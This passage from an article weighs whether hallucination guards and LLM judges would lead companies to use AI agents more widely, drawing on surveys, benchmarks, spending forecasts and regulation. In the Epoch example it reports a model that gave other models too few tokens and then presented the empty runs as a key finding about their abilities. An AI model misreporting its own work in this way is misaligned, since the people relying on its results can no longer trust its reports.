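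This is suggestive at best. The question covers only whether AI had any effect on profit, so a company whose gain doubled would give the same answer as before. Profits may also take longer to appear. McKinsey's explanation is that the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". Nearly three quarters of the companies that gained most from AI had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the rest. But McKinsey sells advice on this kind of redesign, and a company already making money from AI may be more willing to reorganise around it.

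Together, the surveys support the claim that unreliability holds companies back, but only for companies that already run AI agents or are close to doing so. Integration and cost also constrain these companies. Most other businesses give reasons for holding back that have little to do with errors.

### How many of the mistakes are hallucinations?

None of these surveys separates hallucinations from other mistakes, so the second step needs evidence about what AI gets wrong at work. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In the October 2026 round, the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had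 submitted it.

A groundedness check might have helped little with one failure. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens to answer with, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A guard that compared the report with the logs would confirm the 22% figure, but the mistake was in how GPT-6 Astra interpreted it. Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, and a guard would find nothing to flag in it.

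In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models in the next round met Epoch's standard for employees either. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution in using such models to judge quality.

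Epoch's tasks call for more judgement than most company work. Agents that follow a fixed policy should be easier to check, but they too can fail without writing anything false. The data and evaluation company Toloka tests agents that have to look up a policy, use a company's software and leave its records in the right state. In Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, the best model completed 57.8% of the tasks correctly in all five attempts. Even a model that succeeded 90% of the time on every task would score only 59% on this measure. Toloka sells services to people with this problem, and newer models may do better. But some of these failures will be wrong database entries, which a check on the agent's final message could miss.

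How much a guard helps depends on what share of a system's errors are hallucinations. Suppose a system gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and its guard catches 80% of hallucinations. If eight of the ten errors are hallucinations, as they might be for a chatbot that answers policy questions, the guard catches about six errors. If only two are hallucinations, as seems more likely for research or design work, it catches one or two, and the company still needs someone to read every answer.

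### What companies spend on guards

Studies of individual guards show that some remove a large share of hallucinations, but there have been few proper trials of deployed products. Spending might roughly indicate whether companies find the results worth paying for. According to IT Brew, Gartner estimates that companies put less than 1% of their AI agent budgets into guardian agents in 2026 and expects that share to reach 5 to 7% by 2028. In June 2025, Gartner had forecast that guardian agents would make up at least 10 to 15% of the AI agent market by 2030.

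Companies may see a need for guards despite the low figure for 2026. In Pan and colleagues' survey, about half of the developers who described how they evaluate their agents used an LLM judge. A team can set one up by writing a prompt for a model it already pays for, so the cost would probably never appear in a budget for guardian agents. Delay doesn't seem to deter many teams. Two thirds of the agents in the survey could take minutes or longer to respond, which is enough time for a slow judge.

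The forecasts are weaker evidence than the estimate. People are often wrong even about what their own company will do. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. TechInformed describes a more encouraging result from a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. In late 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14%. Two years later, over 20% expected to be using AI in six months, and just over 21% were. These predictions all covered a year or less, while Gartner's forecast covers five years and a type of product that hardly existed at the time of the forecast.

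Gartner also sells research on guardian agents, so its forecasts help to create the market they describe. Even an accurate forecast would show only that companies will spend the money. Much of it may go on security. Gartner's definition includes software that protects against hijacked agents and stolen passwords, so a bank could spend 10% of its agent budget on guardian agents without checking any factual claims. IT Brew also reports that the security firms CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Check Point have bought companies moving into the field.

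Guards also need supervision, which adds to their cost beyond the purchase price. Gartner advises companies to monitor guardian agents in real time and keep timestamped logs that nobody can alter. A second AI system could do some of this, but it would need supervision too, so eventually a person has to check a sample of what the guard let through.

### Where a guard could widen use

Two of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed already work this way. An LLM judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts read the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. One of the teams works in healthcare, where mistakes matter, and its agent helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval.

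This can save experts a lot of reading. If a guard flags 150 of 1,000 cases a day and experts read those plus a random 5% of the rest, they read about 190 cases instead of 1,000. The random sample also lets the company estimate how many errors the guard misses. A company that couldn't afford to have experts read everything might be able to afford this. Pan and colleagues don't report how many cases the two teams let through unread or how many of those were wrong, so it isn't clear how well the arrangement works.

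A guard might also make a cheaper model acceptable. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. A company could give such tasks to a cheap model and send only the flagged answers to an expensive one. The table below uses invented prices of 1 cent per answer for the cheap model, 10 cents for the expensive one and half a cent for the guard. The cheap model gets 7.8% of its answers wrong and the expensive one 1%. The guard has HalluGuard's catch rate and false alarm rate on RAGTruth.

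| Set-up | Cost per answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 1 cent | 7.8% |
| Cheap model with guard, expensive model redoes flagged answers | 3 cents | 1.9% |
| Expensive model alone | 10 cents | 1% |

A company that can tolerate 2% wrong answers saves 70% of the cost, but one that can tolerate only 1% has to pay for the better model. The 1.9% figure is also a little low, because the flagged answers are probably harder than average for the better model too.

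Few of the interviewed teams would need this saving. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models, often the best available, because the cost was negligible compared with the wages of the doctors or engineers they were helping. The saving matters more for large volumes of simple tasks, and for companies that can't send their data to an outside provider. Some of the three teams that used open models did so because regulations kept them from sharing sensitive data. A bank in that position is limited to models it can run itself, and a guard could reduce a weaker model's errors to a level the bank can accept.

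### What regulators ask for

Regulation hasn't kept the finance industry from using AI. Financial firms use it more than most, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. But regulated firms have to show how they control their systems, and a guard that logs each claim, its evidence and the verdict gives them a record they can use for this.

The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, to be appropriately accurate throughout their life. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metric was used. The Act sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require a hallucination guard, but a provider could use one to reach its declared accuracy. The guard's records could also support the automatic logging that the Act requires.

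However, the Act also requires that people can oversee a high-risk system and override its output. A guard can direct their attention to doubtful cases, but it can't take their place. So the lender, which most needs a record of its checks, can save the least on human oversight. An airline's refund chatbot isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these accuracy rules don't apply to it, but the airline must still make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

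In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile of the risks of generative AI. The profile calls hallucination "confabulation" and suggests comparing a system's output with known correct answers, using both people and automated methods. It also suggests checking the sources and citations in the output, both before the system is released and while it is in use. A guard could do much of this source and citation checking. The profile is voluntary, but following it can bring some legal protection. Under the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it finds a violation of the Act through its own internal review and substantially complies with the profile.

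### Why a guard may not change a company's plans

Better models may close the reliability gap before guards do. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The improvement came from a better model, without a guard. A company that expects a similar improvement within months may prefer to wait, since a guard bought now would soon have fewer errors to catch.

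Companies may also keep their reviewers whatever the guard achieves. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the developers who described how they evaluate their agents relied on people to check the output. In the interviews, every team with an LLM judge paired it with human review. Most of the agents (68%) take no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. Pan and colleagues think human review may last, because people supply knowledge of the field that the agents lack and because some mistakes are discovered very late. For example, an error by an AI agent handling insurance may surface only when the company loses money or a patient's approval is delayed, and until then nobody can tell whether the guard was right to pass the output.

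Some of this caution probably comes from not knowing the error rate, and a guard alone doesn't fix that. A team without a test set can't measure how much its guard helps. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring. For them, a few hundred carefully labelled answers might do more to justify wider use than a guard would.

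A guard doesn't change who is liable, since the tribunal's reasoning in the Air Canada case didn't depend on what software the airline ran behind its chatbot. A guard could help a company argue that it took reasonable care. But the guard's logs could hurt the company in court if they show that it delivered an answer the guard had flagged. A cautious legal department might have employees review every flagged answer, which costs money, or not let the chatbot handle refunds at all.

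Before buying a guard, a company can ask whoever has to approve wider use what error rate they would accept. If they can't name one, or would still want someone to read every answer even at an error rate of 0.1%, then the obstacle is something else, such as fear of liability, an old booking system or lack of interest, and the company would do better to look into that first.
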